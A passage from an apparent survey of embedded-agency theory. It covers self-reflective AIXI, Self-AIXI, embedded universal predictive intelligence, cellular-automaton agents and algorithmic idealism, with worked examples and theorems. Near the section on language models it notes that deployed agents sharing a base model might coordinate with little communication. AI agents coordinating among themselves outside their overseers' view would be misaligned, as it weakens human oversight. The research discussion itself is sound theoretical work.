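The left side is the expected reward of a hardened AIXI whose choices are corrupted, and the right side is what ordinary AIXI would receive if the corruption were one of the rules of its world. Engineers could use this to teach the agent about anvils. If they harmlessly disturb its memory a few times, the agent can learn which physical events change its behavior and infer that a crushing blow would change that behavior permanently. The agent still has no hypothesis in which the hardware computes its choices.

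Self-reflective AIXI needs no modification to handle corruption of its actions, since its hypotheses already cover those actions. Wyeth's argument for this assumes that every action always keeps some fixed chance of happening despite the corruption, so the agent sees the results of each one. Its estimates then approach the true values, accounting for future corruption.

The two designs differ when the corruption is systematic. If someone swaps the robot's wires for left and right, hardened AIXI can learn to choose right to go left. Self-reflective AIXI keeps choosing left and going right. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should specify which action the agent wants if it has control. That is a fair account of what the formula means, but the behavior would still be a fault in a robot that people have to use.

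If the agent has an oracle, it matters little whether it holds one joint belief about its actions and environment or, like Self-AIXI, a separate belief about each. Wyeth shows that each approach assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns. Self-AIXI's policy class can include a policy that matches the joint belief's prediction of the next action, so Self-AIXI can learn that the same laws govern its behavior and its surroundings. Self-reflective AIXI can likewise learn that it is separate from its environment, if it is.

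The robot with the screwdriver can therefore believe that damage to its circuit board will change what it does, which it could not believe with reflective AIXI. But the oracle fills in any missing probability, so every hypothesis describes a history that continues forever, and the robot's model must still supply some actions and percepts after the board has broken. The design also does not help with the test on size. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to address limited computing power directly, because an agent with unlimited power has no reason to use a calculator or a notepad.

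Wyeth also leaves open what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its next decision. The agent gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so unlike the agent choosing between $5 and $10, it never has to divide by zero. But its forecast of what would follow an action it almost certainly won't take could depend on very unlikely hypotheses.

### Sink or swim

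An agent that doubts its own future choices can also do so without good reason. Appel, who co-authored infra-Bayesianism, suggested an example to Wyeth in which an agent wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown.

Reaching the other island has a value of 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, and does so. Self-reflective AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it gives itself a 40% chance of swimming, jumping is worth 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so it stays. It would certainly swim once in the water, because it would then be choosing between 1 and 0, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

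An agent that has never entered the water or the contaminated room faces the same problem in both cases, which is deciding how far to trust itself there. It should distrust itself in the room but not in the water. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent, because an agent that simply plans ahead trusts itself in both places.

The example also shows why the Self-AIXI paper has its condition. According to Wyeth, the condition amounts to assuming the agent already knows it will swim, and so "essentially assumes the conclusion".

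### The theorem about self-trust

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one. Let $\psi$ be the true environment, which is deterministic, and let $\psi^{\pi_S}$ be the distribution over histories that results when the agent follows its own policy there. The proposed theorem was that for every margin $\varepsilon$ there is some $\delta>0$ such that

$$\xi\ge(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\pi_S}_{\psi}\ge V^{*}_{\psi}-\varepsilon$$

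An agent is close to optimal if it is confident enough that it is in $\psi$ and will keep following its own policy. Wyeth hoped this would let an agent start out trusting itself and still learn about corruption later.

Wyeth added a note to the post marking the theorem as "currently broken". The proof relied on the agent's estimates being accurate for every action, but confidence of this kind makes them accurate only for actions the agent takes. The agent can underestimate the others.

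In the swimmer example, suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will follow its own policy, which is to stay on the island. This hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so when the agent considers a jump and treats it as evidence, it rules the hypothesis out. Its forecast then depends entirely on the remaining 0.1% of its belief. If that leads it to expect to sink, it stays, as it predicted, and loses 0.5 however small $\delta$ is.

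The problem arises because the agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about its own policy. The formula printed in the Self-AIXI paper doesn't update the self-model on that action. Wyeth and colleagues consider this an error, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper and would make the agent a causal decision theorist, which judges an action only by its effects. With that formula, though, the swimmer would remain 99.9% confident in its own policy while considering the jump. Its policy is to swim after entering the water, so it would jump. At least in this example, the harm from self-prediction depends on the decision theory used with it.

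Wyeth doubted that the theorem was true as stated, but thought it might hold for a special choice of oracle. The note was still there in May 2026, and none of the titles of Wyeth's later posts, up to August 2026, mentions a fix.

The closest result to a proof without the disputed condition is for a modified agent. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) have Self-AIXI choose its action at random on a small fraction $\tau$ of its steps. They prove that this agent becomes nearly optimal if its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy. By their argument, its eventual shortfall is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the greatest possible future reward is scaled to 1. If $\tau$ is 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this bound is 0.02.

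Random choices solve the swimmer's problem because its own policy now gives jumping a small positive probability, so a jump no longer refutes its belief that it is following that policy. With two actions available, it will jump at random about once in 2,000 steps, almost certainly swim, and learn that it can trust itself to swim after jumping. The same technique works for AIQI, the main subject of Kim and Lee's paper, which has no model of its environment and directly predicts its own future reward. AIQI also needs a grain of truth, because the reward it predicts depends on its own policy.

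But random exploration is a poor solution when the environment can destroy the agent. Catt and colleagues had accepted a weaker kind of convergence partly because agents that meet the strongest standards of long-run optimality "die with certainty". For example, a robot that always holds a screwdriver and sometimes acts at random will eventually push the screwdriver through its own circuit board.

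## Embedded universal predictive intelligence, 2025

Self-reflective AIXI grew out of work on a single agent. In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, together with Hutter and others, published a closely related theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They reached it by studying agents that learn while interacting with each other. When several agents learn at once, each has to predict others that are predicting it, so each has a reason to model itself.

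Wyeth, who had no part in the work, announced it on an online forum as a substantial advance. Members of the team joined the discussion and explained that they had wanted a formal theory of self-modeling and of how agents understand each other's minds. This was difficult and led them to AIXI and reflective oracles. They had thought of a joint belief about actions and percepts independently of Wyeth, and had done most of their work before Wyeth and colleagues' 2025 paper on reflective oracles appeared.

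### Beliefs about whole universes

In this theory, a universe is an agent's policy together with its environment. Formally, it is a probability distribution $\lambda$ over histories, in which the agent's actions alternate with its percepts. The probability $\lambda(a\mid h)$ that action $a$ follows history $h$ describes the agent. The probability $\lambda(e\mid ha)$ that percept $e$ comes next describes the environment, which may contain other agents. An embedded Bayesian agent gives each universe in some class a prior weight $w(\lambda)$ and predicts with the mixture

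$$\rho(h)=\sum_{\lambda}w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$$

Like joint AIXI, the agent uses both its own actions and its percepts to update the weights. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, assuming percepts follow $\rho(e\mid ha)$. It therefore treats an action it is only considering as evidence about which universe it is in.

Meulemans and colleagues chose this evidential rule partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation and because today's machine-learning models also estimate conditional probabilities. They argue that it suits an embedded agent, since nothing outside the universe sets the agent's action. But whether an action is useful evidence depends on the prior, and in the earlier example the same rule made joint AIXI go left for no good reason.

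The prior can make it useful if agents resemble each other. Two AI systems may run the same base model, and two animals may share genes, so what one does is evidence about the other. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity. For a universe made up of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$, they measure it by

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose a policy has a weight of 1/1,024, and the agent gives probability 0.2 to the only other player being an exact copy of itself. With probability 0.8, it treats the other player's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. The universe in which both run this policy then has a weight of about 1/5,100. If the agent's beliefs about itself and the other player were separate, the weight would be about 1/1,000,000, so $S$ is 7.7 bits. By the usual bound, the agent's total prediction penalty in this universe is at most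 12.3 units with the joint belief and 20 with separate ones. These are only upper limits, but the paper also proves that the joint belief predicts at least as well on average when universes are weighted by the agent's own prior.

If $S$ is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Solomonoff's prior never meets this condition, whichever universal machine is used. A program can describe only once a component that the policy and the environment share, so $S$ has no upper bound across pairs of policies and environments.

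### The prisoner's dilemma against a likely copy

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the other player will match its choice, whichever choice it makes. The agent's expected payoff is $2p$ for cooperating and $p+3(1-p)=3-2p$ for defecting.

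| Chance of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperation is better once $p$ exceeds 3/4. A causal decision theorist defects even when it is certain that the other player is its copy, because defecting adds 1 to its payoff whatever the other player does.

An agent usually isn't told $p$. Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated game in which two identical agents don't know that they are identical and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise expects an opponent drawn independently from a prior over policies. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an independent opponent, so the agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not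 to be a copy. This agrees with the table, because if an independent opponent is equally likely to make either move, a 50% chance of a copy makes $p$ 3/4.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2. Both agents defect in the first round, and each sees that the other made the same move. A copy was certain to do so, but an independent opponent was not, so both become more confident that they face a copy. Let $m_k$ be the share of the prior held by policies that defect $k$ times in a row against a defector. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

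$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

With some invented values for $m_k$, the game goes like this:

| Rounds played | $m_k$ | Probability of a copy | Next move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both cooperate forever, because further matching moves can only strengthen their belief that they are copies. But if $\alpha$ is too small, they never start cooperating. Some policies defect forever against a defector, and no amount of mutual defection can rule them out. If these policies have a total prior probability of 0.1, the agents eventually cooperate only if $\alpha$ is above $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.09. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, they defect in every round.

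Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a simplicity prior favors a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the copy with only one particular different agent, and the weights of the many possible different agents add up. In their own example, the universe with two copies of a complex policy outweighs any single universe that pairs that policy with a different, equally complex one, even if $\alpha$ is 0.01. The size of $\alpha$ depends on how many bits it takes to specify that the other player is a copy, and therefore on the choice of universal machine.

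### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others would keep their policies if it changed its own. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is therefore not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to defecting would expect a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The new equilibria do not rely on this assumption.

A subjective embedded equilibrium is a set of policies and beliefs that meets two conditions:

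1. Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs about the universe.
2. Those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens.

The agents' beliefs about what never happens can be wrong, but an agent needs some such beliefs to compare its options. An agent that is certain to cooperate can't calculate what defecting would lead to, just as the agent that knows it will take the $10 can't evaluate the $5. Meulemans and colleagues define the missing expectations as a limit. Suppose the agent assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to both players cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small, the agent expects the other player to defect if it defects itself, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 2. Meulemans and colleagues keep that expectation when $\varepsilon$ reaches zero, which makes mutual cooperation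 an equilibrium.

An embedded equilibrium takes these expectations from a shared distribution over the universes that could have existed. This distribution might reflect a fact of nature, such as kinship, or a designer's decision to train copies of one agent against each other. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the players' choices always match under the distribution. If their choices are unrelated, the embedded equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded.

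This solves the $5 and $10 puzzle only because someone supplies the answer. In the subjective version, the answer comes from the prior, and experience never corrects it.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns repeated games in which every player sees every move and knows its own payoffs. Let $\mu_i^{\pi_i}$ be the true universe from agent $i$'s point of view, consisting of its environment $\mu_i$ and its policy $\pi_i$. Suppose that for every agent there is a constant $c_i>0$ such that

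$$\rho_i(h)\;\ge\;c_i\,\mu_i^{\pi_i}(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

and that $\rho_i$ gives no finite history probability zero. Then for every margin $\varepsilon$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents' policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium in which the beliefs are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. If all players also share the same mixture, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

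The inequality is the grain-of-truth condition again, but it is harder to meet here than for AIXI because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior. Changing the prior therefore also changes the universe the prior has to cover.

The guarantee is much weaker outside repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs, because agents that fear departing from their routines may never test that fear, as in the earlier example of Matching Pennies. They note that evidential reasoning could make this worse, because an agent can also treat departing from its routine as evidence that it is in a bad universe.

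In this wider setting, the difference from ordinary agents also disappears. An ordinary Bayesian agent can cooperate with its twin if its prior includes an environment that copies its moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it starts to cooperate at the same threshold for $\alpha$ as an embedded agent, but it falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. Embedded agents can reach the same behavior through a true belief, and the paper argues that the belief in a copying environment is harder to justify in advance. This favors the embedded account as a theory of what to believe, but the fact that ordinary agents can also cooperate weakens the claim that this kind of cooperation is beyond them.

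### Two oracles

The theorem is useful only if some large class of universes contains the agents that hold beliefs about that class. Meulemans and colleagues look for a class that includes every computable universe and every universe formed by combining such agents with a computable environment, while adding as few uncomputable universes as possible. They find two such classes.

One uses a reflective oracle, much as Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI does. The agent can plan over an unlimited future, and agents with different priors can share one oracle. But the oracle arbitrarily fills in the missing probability of programs that never stop, which affects the agent's forecasts.

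The other class uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about a single thing, the agent's own mixture. Let $\tau$ be the oracle and $\lambda^\tau_M$ the universe that program $M$ generates when it can consult $\tau$. The mixture is

$$\rho_\tau=\sum_M w_M\,\lambda^\tau_M$$

and the oracle must satisfy, for every bit $b$, history $h$ and fraction $p$,

$$\rho_\tau(b\mid h)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad \rho_\tau(b\mid h)<p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}$$

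If the two numbers are equal, the oracle may answer at random. The definition is circular because the oracle describes a mixture of programs that consult it. The paper nevertheless proves that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, though there may be more than one.

An agent can again find a forecast by repeated halving, and ten queries to the oracle determine the forecast to within about a thousandth. But the construction requires a program to calculate, before it prints each bit and without the oracle's help, the maximum number of queries it will make.

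| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions concern | any program that uses the oracle | the agent's own mixture |
| Missing probability | divided arbitrarily between 0 and 1 | left missing |
| Questions per output bit | unlimited | a limit set in advance |
| Planning | exact, over an unlimited future | approximate, over a limited number of steps |
| Priors | may differ between agents | the same for all agents |

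Neither approach gives an agent that a computer could run. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had shown that a program can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but the existence theorem for the inductor includes no such result. Both approaches also require all agents to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues describe this requirement as a kind of "precomputed consistency" and list it among the theory's limitations.

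In the forum discussion, Wyeth called the differences between the two constructions fairly technical and placed the reflective universal inductor halfway between a reflective-oracle version of Solomonoff induction and logical induction. The comparison with logical induction fits because in both theories a forecaster has to be consistent with programs that react to its forecasts. Unlike a logical inductor, however, the reflective universal inductor is not computable.

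The missing probability is the most useful difference for naturalized induction, because it allows the inductor to consider universes that stop, whereas with a reflective oracle every history goes on forever. Meulemans and colleagues suggest a special symbol for the case in which the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. One hypothesis of the robot with the screwdriver could be a program that simulates the room, derives the robot's actions from the simulated circuit board, and prints nothing more once the board has broken. This hypothesis includes both the end of the robot's history and its cause.

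### How far ahead to trust oneself

The limit on questions prevents an agent that uses the inductor from planning exactly. Instead, it plans $k$ steps ahead, assumes that after that it will behave as its self-model predicts, and tolerates a small error in its estimates. Meulemans and colleagues let $k$ grow without limit and the error shrink to zero. They prove that universes containing such agents belong to the agents' own class, and that the agents converge to approximate subjective equilibria.

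For every fixed number of planning steps $k$, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never approaches its best policy, even though the true universe is in its prior. This theorem also covers Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead, so it disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their "sensible off-policy" condition fails only in exotic cases. Wyeth pointed out the problem at about the same time, but without a rigorous proof. The theorem doesn't show that the condition fails for every universal machine, because the proof uses one chosen to make it fail. Kim and Lee's 2026 result is consistent with the theorem, since their version of Self-AIXI avoids the problem by sometimes acting at random.

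If the swimmer who doubts that it will swim plans two steps ahead, it assumes that it will make the best choice once it is in the water, so it jumps in and swims. But the robot in the radioactive room would make the same assumption and plan to work carefully there, although its self-model correctly predicts that it will often misbehave. An agent with an unlimited horizon ignores its self-model altogether when it plans, so it is as overconfident as AIXI in this respect, even though it has learned to predict its own actions.

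### Language models as joint predictors

Meulemans and colleagues also regard their agent as an idealized version of AI systems built on large language models. Such a model predicts the next token of a sequence, whether that token belongs to an observation or to the system's own action, so it makes joint predictions, as the mixture $\rho$ does. It also avoids an endless loop of "I predict that you predict" when it answers, because it doesn't simulate everyone involved.

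However, these systems learn differently from the ideal agent, which starts from a simplicity prior and updates it exactly over one unbroken life. Developers train a language model by adjusting it gradually on batches of separate episodes, and usually treat the resulting predictor only as a starting point for further training on rewards. Whether training can make a network approximate the ideal kind of prediction is an open problem. Functional similarity is the idea most likely to matter in practice sooner. Many deployed agents share a base model, and they might coordinate with little communication if each used its own likely behavior to predict what the others will do.

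### What the theory requires of an embedded agent

In an appendix, Meulemans and colleagues set out what they want from a Bayesian theory of embedded intelligence. For a single agent, the requirements are:

1. The theory considers a countable class of policies that includes all computable ones.
2. It considers a class of environments that includes all computable ones.
3. It considers a class of universes that includes all computable ones.
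4. Any policy in the first class, combined with any environment in the second, gives a universe in the third.
5. One of the policies belongs to an agent that holds beliefs over all those universes and plans with them.

Joint AIXI fails the last requirement because its policy is too hard to compute, so the universe that policy creates is not among its hypotheses. A version for several agents adds the requirement that fixing the policies of some agents must give another environment in the class, so that one agent's environment can contain other agents. Both the reflective oracle and the inductor meet these requirements, although agents using the inductor only approximate the best policy, to any desired accuracy.

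Unlike the 2018 survey of embedded agency, the list is precise enough that a proposal can definitely pass or fail it. But it mainly requires that the agent's policy be among the things the agent can think about. Meulemans and colleagues say that they leave out other aspects of embedded agency, such as the possibility that an agent changes its own policy or that the environment changes it. The requirements therefore don't cover a robot that rewires itself, or radiation that flips bits in a robot's memory.

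The word "embedded" has a narrower meaning here than in Soares's report. AIXI and its environment are two machines that exchange symbols. In the new theory, one machine writes the actions and percepts in turn on a single tape. This is an improvement because the same simulated laws can now produce both the agent's behavior and its surroundings. But a fixed code still determines which bits are actions and which are percepts, and the agent's forecasts depend on that code. A program that simulates a physical world has to translate the state of a robot's motors and camera into the code, and this translation makes the program longer. So each hypothesis still contains the bridge rules that Kosoy and Appel wanted to remove.

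The theory does best on two of the six tests, location and options. Under its definition, a universe contains a given agent when the actions in the universe's histories follow that agent's policy. The theory also defines what an untaken action would have led to. However, its definition of containment concerns only behavior, and the agent never has to find itself among physical objects because the tape marks its actions in advance. The agent's goals are still rewards that arrive with its percepts, so a goal about diamonds is no easier to state than before.

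The theory makes no progress on the test of size beyond the 2015 work on reflective oracles. Its agent has an oracle and unlimited time, and the grain-of-truth condition requires the agent's prior to cover the exact universe it lives in. Meulemans and colleagues expect any agent people can build to violate this condition, and they don't know whether its predictions would then get slightly worse or fail badly.

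## Defining what it is to be embedded, 2025 to 2026

In 2015 Soares left open what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm. Meulemans and colleagues answer this question for what an agent does, but not for what it is made of. Other researchers working at about the same time define the agent as part of the world's computation, or look for the smallest model that covers both the agent and its surroundings. Still others deny that there has to be a world that contains the agent.

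### An agent made of cells

Researchers in continual learning, the study of agents that never stop learning, often start from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent should keep adapting rather than settle on a fixed solution. In experiments, they usually make the world bigger than the agent by capping the agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues instead derive the cap from the agent's place inside the world.

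Their world is a universal-local environment. It has countably many sites, each of which holds one of finitely many symbols, and only finitely many sites are not blank. It must be able to simulate any algorithm, and every site must change by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighborhood of that site. Conway's Game of Life meets both conditions. Orseau and Ring put an agent into a cellular automaton in 2012 but didn't study how an agent with limited capacity should learn.

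An embedded automaton occupies three finite sets of sites: $X$ for inputs, $Y$ for outputs and $\Theta$ for memory. If $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ are the symbols on these sites, then

$$y=\pi(x,\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x,\theta)$$

where $\theta'$ is the memory after the update. The functions $\pi$ and $u$ describe what the environment's own rule does to those sites over some number of steps. Suppose $X$ consists of exactly the outside sites that can affect the memory during an update. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton then faces a partially observable environment, the standard setting in which an agent sees only part of a hidden state. The usual division between agent and environment is then a theorem about some arrangements of sites, whereas AIXI assumes it.

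This definition allows a better account of damage than AIXI does. A screwdriver can reach the robot's memory only through the surrounding sites, so it counts as an input, one that leaves the memory in a useless arrangement. But the definition identifies the automaton with a fixed region, so the wreckage still counts as the same automaton, and a robot that moves to other sites does not. Someone also has to specify which sites make up the agent, whereas Kosoy and Appel look for manifest facts about the agent's program anywhere in the universe.

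The automaton's capacity is at most the size of its memory, which is finite. An automaton with ten two-valued cells has 1,024 possible states, so if its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 updates. Its surroundings have no such limit. Lewandowski and colleagues add that an automaton can't read or write arbitrarily fine details of the world, because it needs some minimum number of sites, and that the world may need several steps to carry out one of the automaton's.

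### Interactivity

To measure what an agent does with its capacity, Lewandowski and colleagues define interactivity. Let $b$ be the agent's behavior, meaning its sequence of inputs and outputs, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$I_T=K(b_{\text{future}})-K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}})$$

An agent scores high only if its behavior is complicated but predictable from what came before. An agent that outputs only zeros scores almost nothing because its future is simple. An agent that passes on the results of coin tosses also scores almost nothing, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

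The main theorem is that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity $C$:

$$\alpha C-c\;\le\;\max I_T\;\le\;C+c$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1 and $c$ is a constant. The lower limit comes from an automaton that uses part of its memory to simulate a smaller automaton and the rest to store its past. It then searches all possible futures for the one with the best score.

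The proof of the upper limit assumes that the automaton generates its own behavior, but behavior includes inputs, which can come from the surroundings. If the surroundings keep feeding in the same random string of a million bits, the past predicts the future, and even a tiny automaton that ignores the string scores about a million. The limit makes sense for an agent whose only inputs are its own outputs.

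A second theorem is that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. For automata, any change in memory counts as learning in the proof, so a clock would count as learning. An automaton that plays a stored random string in a loop would also score highly without adapting to anything. For agents built from neural networks, Lewandowski and colleagues replace $K$, which is uncomputable, with prediction error. The score is then the error of a frozen predictor minus the error of one that keeps learning, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition. The need to keep adapting therefore comes more from the choice of goal than from being embedded.

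In the experiments, the agent saw only its own actions. A neural network computed each action, a list of 1,000 numbers, from the previous one, while a linear predictor tried to learn what would come later. At every step the program generated the next 10 actions, compared the errors of the frozen predictor and the learning predictor, and adjusted the network to widen the gap. Deep networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, soon fell to low scores and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks kept their scores up by producing slowly changing waves, which a linear predictor could follow only by updating constantly. Their scores improved slightly with width and much more with depth.

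The networks had at most four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that training through 10 steps gives a four-layer network an effective depth of 40, and that the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. None of the agents ran inside a universal-local environment, so the experiments compare continual learning methods and don't test the account of embedding.

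That account makes progress on the test of environments because it specifies when a world contains a given automaton. It applies to the real world only if physics is a universal, local process on discrete sites. On the test of size, it includes a proof that the agent is smaller than its world, but doesn't explain how the agent could reason about a world it can't compute. The training algorithm learns to generate a stream of behavior that stays learnable, but it has no hypotheses about the sites the agent is made of.

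### The smallest model of agent and world together

An agent that wants to predict its world and itself may not need to know what either is made of. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, ask how large a purely predictive model has to be. They use computational mechanics, a theory that groups past histories by what they imply about the future. In the joint model, two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same state if

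$$\Pr(\text{future actions and observations}\mid h)=\Pr(\text{future actions and observations}\mid h')$$

The environment model instead groups histories that give the same predictions of observations for every possible sequence of future actions. The agent model groups histories that give the same predictions of actions for every possible sequence of future observations.

Baltieri and colleagues' example has an environment with two hidden states, 0 and 1. The action "reset" sets the state by a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action a sensor reports the state, and here it is wrong 10% of the time. The agent is a simple controller that resets and then holds once. If the sensor reads 1 after that hold, the agent holds once more before resetting. Otherwise it resets immediately.

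The joint model of this system has five states:

| What has just happened | Next action | Chance the hidden state is 1 | Chance the next reading is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The controller has finished its holds | reset | irrelevant | 0.50 |
| Reset, reading 1 | hold | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Reset, reading 0 | hold | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Reset, reading 1, then hold, reading 1 | hold | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Reset, reading 0, then hold, reading 1 | hold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

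The top and bottom rows predict the same reading but different actions, so they are separate states. In the top row, the hidden state no longer matters because the controller is about to erase it.

The agent model needs three states, one for each of the controller's modes: about to reset, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold again. The environment model needs infinitely many because it has to cover agents that hold forever, and each further reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the hidden state is 1 by nine. The joint model therefore has more states than the agent model, but only finitely many. In general, no simple rule connects the sizes of the three models. If pairs of environment and agent states contain enough information to predict the whole interaction, the joint model has at most as many states as there are pairs, but in this example that limit is infinite.

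Baltieri and colleagues find a firmer connection when they restrict the environment model to actions the agent might really take. In joint state $s$, the restricted model predicts observation $o$ after action $a$ by division:

$$\Pr(o\mid a,s)=\frac{\Pr(a,o\mid s)}{\Pr(a\mid s)}$$

If the agent never takes action $a$ in that state, the model outputs a failure symbol from then on. The joint model fully determines this restricted model, which has at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the restricted model has six states, five ordinary ones and one for failure. The agent model restricted in the same way has four.

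These results show that a model of oneself and one's world can be compact partly because it omits what would happen if one acted differently. The restricted model returns only the failure symbol when queried about what would follow if the controller held when it was due to reset. The agent that knows it will take the $10 has the same trouble when it considers the $5. Soares's test on options requires an answer in such cases.

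The example is more encouraging about size, because an agent could hold a model that includes itself. The controller's three modes are too few to keep track of the five joint states, but a controller with five modes could keep track of them and behave in exactly the same way, so the joint model would still have five states. This is possible because the model covers actions and readings but not the circuits that produce them. It can represent a broken circuit board only as a change in the pattern of actions.

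The models also don't help locate an agent in a world, since Baltieri and colleagues fix in advance which symbols are actions and which are observations. The models don't include a learning method either, and their definitions start from the exact probabilities of a process whose statistics never change. Baltieri and colleagues suggest using the models as reference points for testing whether a trained neural network's internal states track its environment, its own behavior or the interaction between them.

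### Doing without a containing world

Soares's question assumes that there is a world for the agent to be in. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, drops this assumption. Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient wants to know whether they will wake up there. A list of every physical fact about the body and the computer doesn't answer this, and neither would asking the simulated person, who would remember being the patient in any case. Müller thinks that the question nevertheless has an objective answer in terms of chances, and bases the theory on two postulates:

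1. At any moment, an agent is a "self state", an abstract pattern that determines everything there is to say about the agent, including its past and future.
2. An agent in self state $x$ will be in another self state next, and the chance of each successor is the one that a universal method of induction would assign to it, given a full description of $x$.

The pattern has no location. If a brain on a planet and a computer elsewhere both realize it, there is no fact about which of the two the agent is. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) rightly classes this as a substantive hypothesis, since the mathematics of induction does not imply it.

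In Müller's first formal version, the bit model, self states are finite strings of bits. A string $x$ becomes $x0$ or $x1$ with probabilities given by Solomonoff's normalized prior $\mathbf P$. Solomonoff used his formula to form beliefs about an unknown source of bits, but the bit model uses it as the actual probabilities of the next bit.

The appearance of a world then needs an explanation. Müller proves that for any computable distribution $\mu$, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$,

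$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\big|\mathbf P(b\mid x_{1:n})-\mu(b\mid x_{1:n})\big|=0$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the agent's first $n$ bits and $b$ is the next one. If a program of 20 bits generates $\mu$, the agent has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with experiences that follow $\mu$, and this minimum is higher for simpler processes. Once its experiences follow $\mu$, the agent may as well consider itself part of the process that the program describes. The program has to specify both the laws of that process and the agent's place in it, so the complexity that bridge rules add is still present in another form.

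Other people raise a new difficulty because there are two ways to predict what they will experience. Alice can see a friend's brain in her emergent world and use that world's laws to predict it, but the friend's experiences follow $\mathbf P$, given the friend's self state. Müller proves that the two sets of predictions converge as the friend's string grows, so in ordinary life people share a world. The predictions can differ if the friend's state doesn't contain enough information to determine Alice's world. In Müller's example, someone running a simulation puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of a simulated woman, Charlie, and sees her react with surprise. But the change didn't affect Charlie's self state, so she will most likely go on experiencing a world without the rabbit.

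The theory replaces Soares's test of location with the claim that there is no location to find. Its best result is deriving a preference for simple worlds, which other theories build into the prior. It doesn't account for an agent's options or goals, and it isn't a learning method. Müller notes that an agent can't generally apply the second postulate to itself because it doesn't know its complete self state, and that the probabilities are uncomputable.

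Under the second postulate of Müller's theory, there is always a next self state, and Müller accepts that shutting down a simulation doesn't in general end the lives of those inside it. If the robot with the screwdriver believed this and cared only about its own experiences, it would have no reason to expect them to stop when its circuit board broke. Bensinger had considered it a defect in AIXI that it would expect its experiences to continue. A robot that cared about the room could still predict, from the laws of its emergent world, that the machine with the screwdriver would stop moving.

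### The realist's replies

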